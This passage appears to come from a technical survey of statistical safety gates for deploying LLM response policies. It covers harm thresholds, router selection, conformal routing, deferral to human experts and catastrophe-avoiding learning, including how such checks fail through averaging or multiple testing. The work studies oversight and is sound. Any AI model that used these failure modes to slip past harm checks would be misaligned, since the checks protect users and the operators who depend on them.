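A more serious problem for this purpose is that the test limits the average harm score, not the rate of harmful answers. Suppose 98% of a model's answers score −5 and the other 2% score 10. The average is −4.7, which passes a threshold of 0 or even −4, although one answer in 50 is harmful.

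The threshold also has no fixed meaning because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores, as Latham and Moharrami point out. Safe RLHF used extra training terms to push harmful answers up the cost scale and harmless ones down, but HC-RLHF drops those terms. An operator could avoid the problem by setting a requirement relative to a baseline, such as that a candidate's average cost be no higher than the fallback's on the same prompts, because the unknown level then cancels.

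Replacing the cost scores with harm labels would give the test a clear meaning, but would make the t formula unsafe. If all 50 test answers are harmless, the labels' mean and standard deviation are both zero, so the formula gives an upper bound of zero, whereas the exact (Clopper-Pearson) bound is about 6%. When harm is rare, the operator should use the exact bound in the second step.

Choosing among several tested candidates introduces another error. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (Hu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studies operators who test a set of routers and deploy the cheapest one that passes. To pass, a router had to keep its loss on answered questions below a limit and answer a minimum share of questions. On stored results from 19 task families, at least one router passed in 92% of cases, but the chosen one broke a limit on new data 32% of the time. Routers close to the limits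 tend to be cheap, and those that pass often do so by luck.

| Rule for deploying a router | Cases with a deployment | Deployments that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that passes | 92% | 32% |
| Chosen on separate data, then tested | 63% | 21% |
| Fixed margin of 10 percentage points | 86% | 1.8% |
| Error bars plus a 5-point margin | 86% | 0.7% |
| Formal test that corrects for the number of candidates | 78% | 0.1% |

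The loss limits of 30%, 50% and 70% left room for a margin of five or ten points, but a harm limit of 0.5% is too low for such a margin. An operator who tests eight response policies and then picks the best needs bounds that hold for all eight at once.

### Admitting a response policy for some questions only

A response policy that fails a test on the full set of questions may still be safe on an identifiable subset. Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, use this idea to decide which questions a cheap language model may answer. A logistic regression on the question's embedding gives a score $s(x)$ for how likely the cheap model is to suffice. For each possible threshold, they take the questions in a separate calibration set that score at or above it and calculate the Clopper-Pearson bound on the failure rate. They choose the lowest threshold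 at which this bound is at most a tolerance $\alpha$, and send questions that score below it to the expensive model.

Uddin and Bauer count a failure only if the cheap model is wrong and the expensive one is right. They routed between Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4, with a 10% chance of missing the target.

| Benchmark | Tolerance | Sent to the cheap model | Failure rate among these | Failure rate with an ordinary tuned threshold |
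|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 30% | 37% | 28.0% | 31.7% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 20% | 90% | 19.1% | 19.6% |

The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which roughly means that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. The guarantee covers the average over all routed questions, so some topics can have a higher failure rate. The figures also come from only one split of the data.

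The proof seems to have a gap, because the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid for one threshold fixed in advance, but the method tries many and takes the lowest that passes. This resembles checking a test repeatedly. Uddin and Bauer report that the failure rate falls almost steadily as the threshold rises, but the lowest passing threshold could still have passed by luck. They mention a stricter version that starts from the highest threshold and works downwards.

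The same procedure could decide which novices' questions A may answer, with C taking the rest. Uddin and Bauer give a condition for when this is possible. If $\pi$ is the share of questions on which the response policy is safe, the gate must admit safe questions at least

$$\frac{(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}{\pi\,\alpha}$$

times as readily as unsafe ones. For A among novices, with $\pi=98\%$ and $\alpha=0.5\%$, the ratio is about 4. They consider anything above 2 typically infeasible for a logistic gate. Even a strong gate would need about 460 clean calibration questions above its threshold at 90% confidence.

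### Handing uncertain requests to a person

A selector can also defer to a human expert when its estimates are too uncertain. *MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) adds this option to a contextual bandit with numerical rewards. In each round, the algorithm finds the action with the highest optimistic reward estimate. If that estimate exceeds the pessimistic estimate for the same action by at least a threshold $\Delta$, a human expert chooses the action. Otherwise the algorithm acts alone. It learns from both the observed rewards and the experts' choices.

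If rewards are linear in the features and the confidence sets are valid, no action that MixUCB takes alone is worse than the best one by more than $\Delta$. The number of questions to the expert is at most

$$\frac{10\,\beta\,d}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\beta$ is of order $d\log T$. Halving the threshold therefore quadruples the bound. For seven features, 10,000 requests and $\Delta=0.5$, it is about 18,000, so it would allow the algorithm to ask every time.

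In simulations of about 300 rounds on synthetic data, a version of MixUCB that saw only the expert's choice stopped asking after about 100 rounds, and versions that also saw rewards stopped in fewer than 30. But the simulated experts made mistakes, and two of the three versions earned less total reward than an ordinary bandit that never asked. On real data, the linear model was sometimes badly wrong. On a set of medical images, the best linear reward model earned about a tenth as much as the best linear classifier, and MixUCB did well mainly by following the experts.

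MixUCB's threshold limits lost reward, not harm. To limit harm, the selector would request human help when its harm estimate is too uncertain to tell whether a response policy exceeds the limit. Someone would also have to be available to provide that help while the user waits.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Limiting the rate of harm still allows some harm. That is reasonable for a misleading study tip, which the student can correct and the selector can learn from. It makes little sense for advice that could kill someone, because later good answers don't offset a death and the selector can learn from the first case only after the harm is done.

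If each request carries a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a million requests is 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the risk per request must be at most one in 100 million, and certifying that by the $3/n$ rule would take 300 million answers without a catastrophe.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the sum of rewards with a product. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened yet, the chance of avoiding it for the whole run is $\prod_t\mu_t$. The learner can ask a mentor what to do, and regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the run minus the learner's. This total regret must approach zero while the learner asks less and less often, whereas ordinary guarantees only require the average regret per round to shrink.

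In general this is impossible. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any learner that asks the mentor for help in a share of rounds that goes to zero, some problem makes catastrophe almost certain, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. They divide the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that help in one section reveals nothing about the others. With a million rounds and 10,000 sections, a wrong guess might add an average risk of only one in 40,000. But a learner that guesses wrong in half the rounds makes 500,000 wrong guesses, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million.

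Learning becomes possible if the mentor's rule belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense, and if an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The algorithm learns to imitate the mentor, and requests the mentor's help when a situation is too far from any in which the mentor took the proposed action. It does not need to observe how close it came to a catastrophe.

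When situations have $n$ dimensions, regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. For 10,000 requests, ignoring constants, that is about 2,200 questions in one dimension and about 7,400 in seven, so with seven dimensions a person would handle about three quarters of the traffic. The similarity assumption is also hard to satisfy for text. Changing "adult" to "child" in a question about a dose barely changes the embedding, but it can make a safe answer fatal.

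*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to problems in which actions permanently change later situations. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw, 2025) considers a learner that has no mentor but can abstain without penalty instead of acting. Acting can do unlimited damage, so the algorithm acts only within a trusted region, and only where the evidence doesn't already show harm. For an assistant, abstaining means refusing to answer, which is safe only if the refusal doesn't harm the user.
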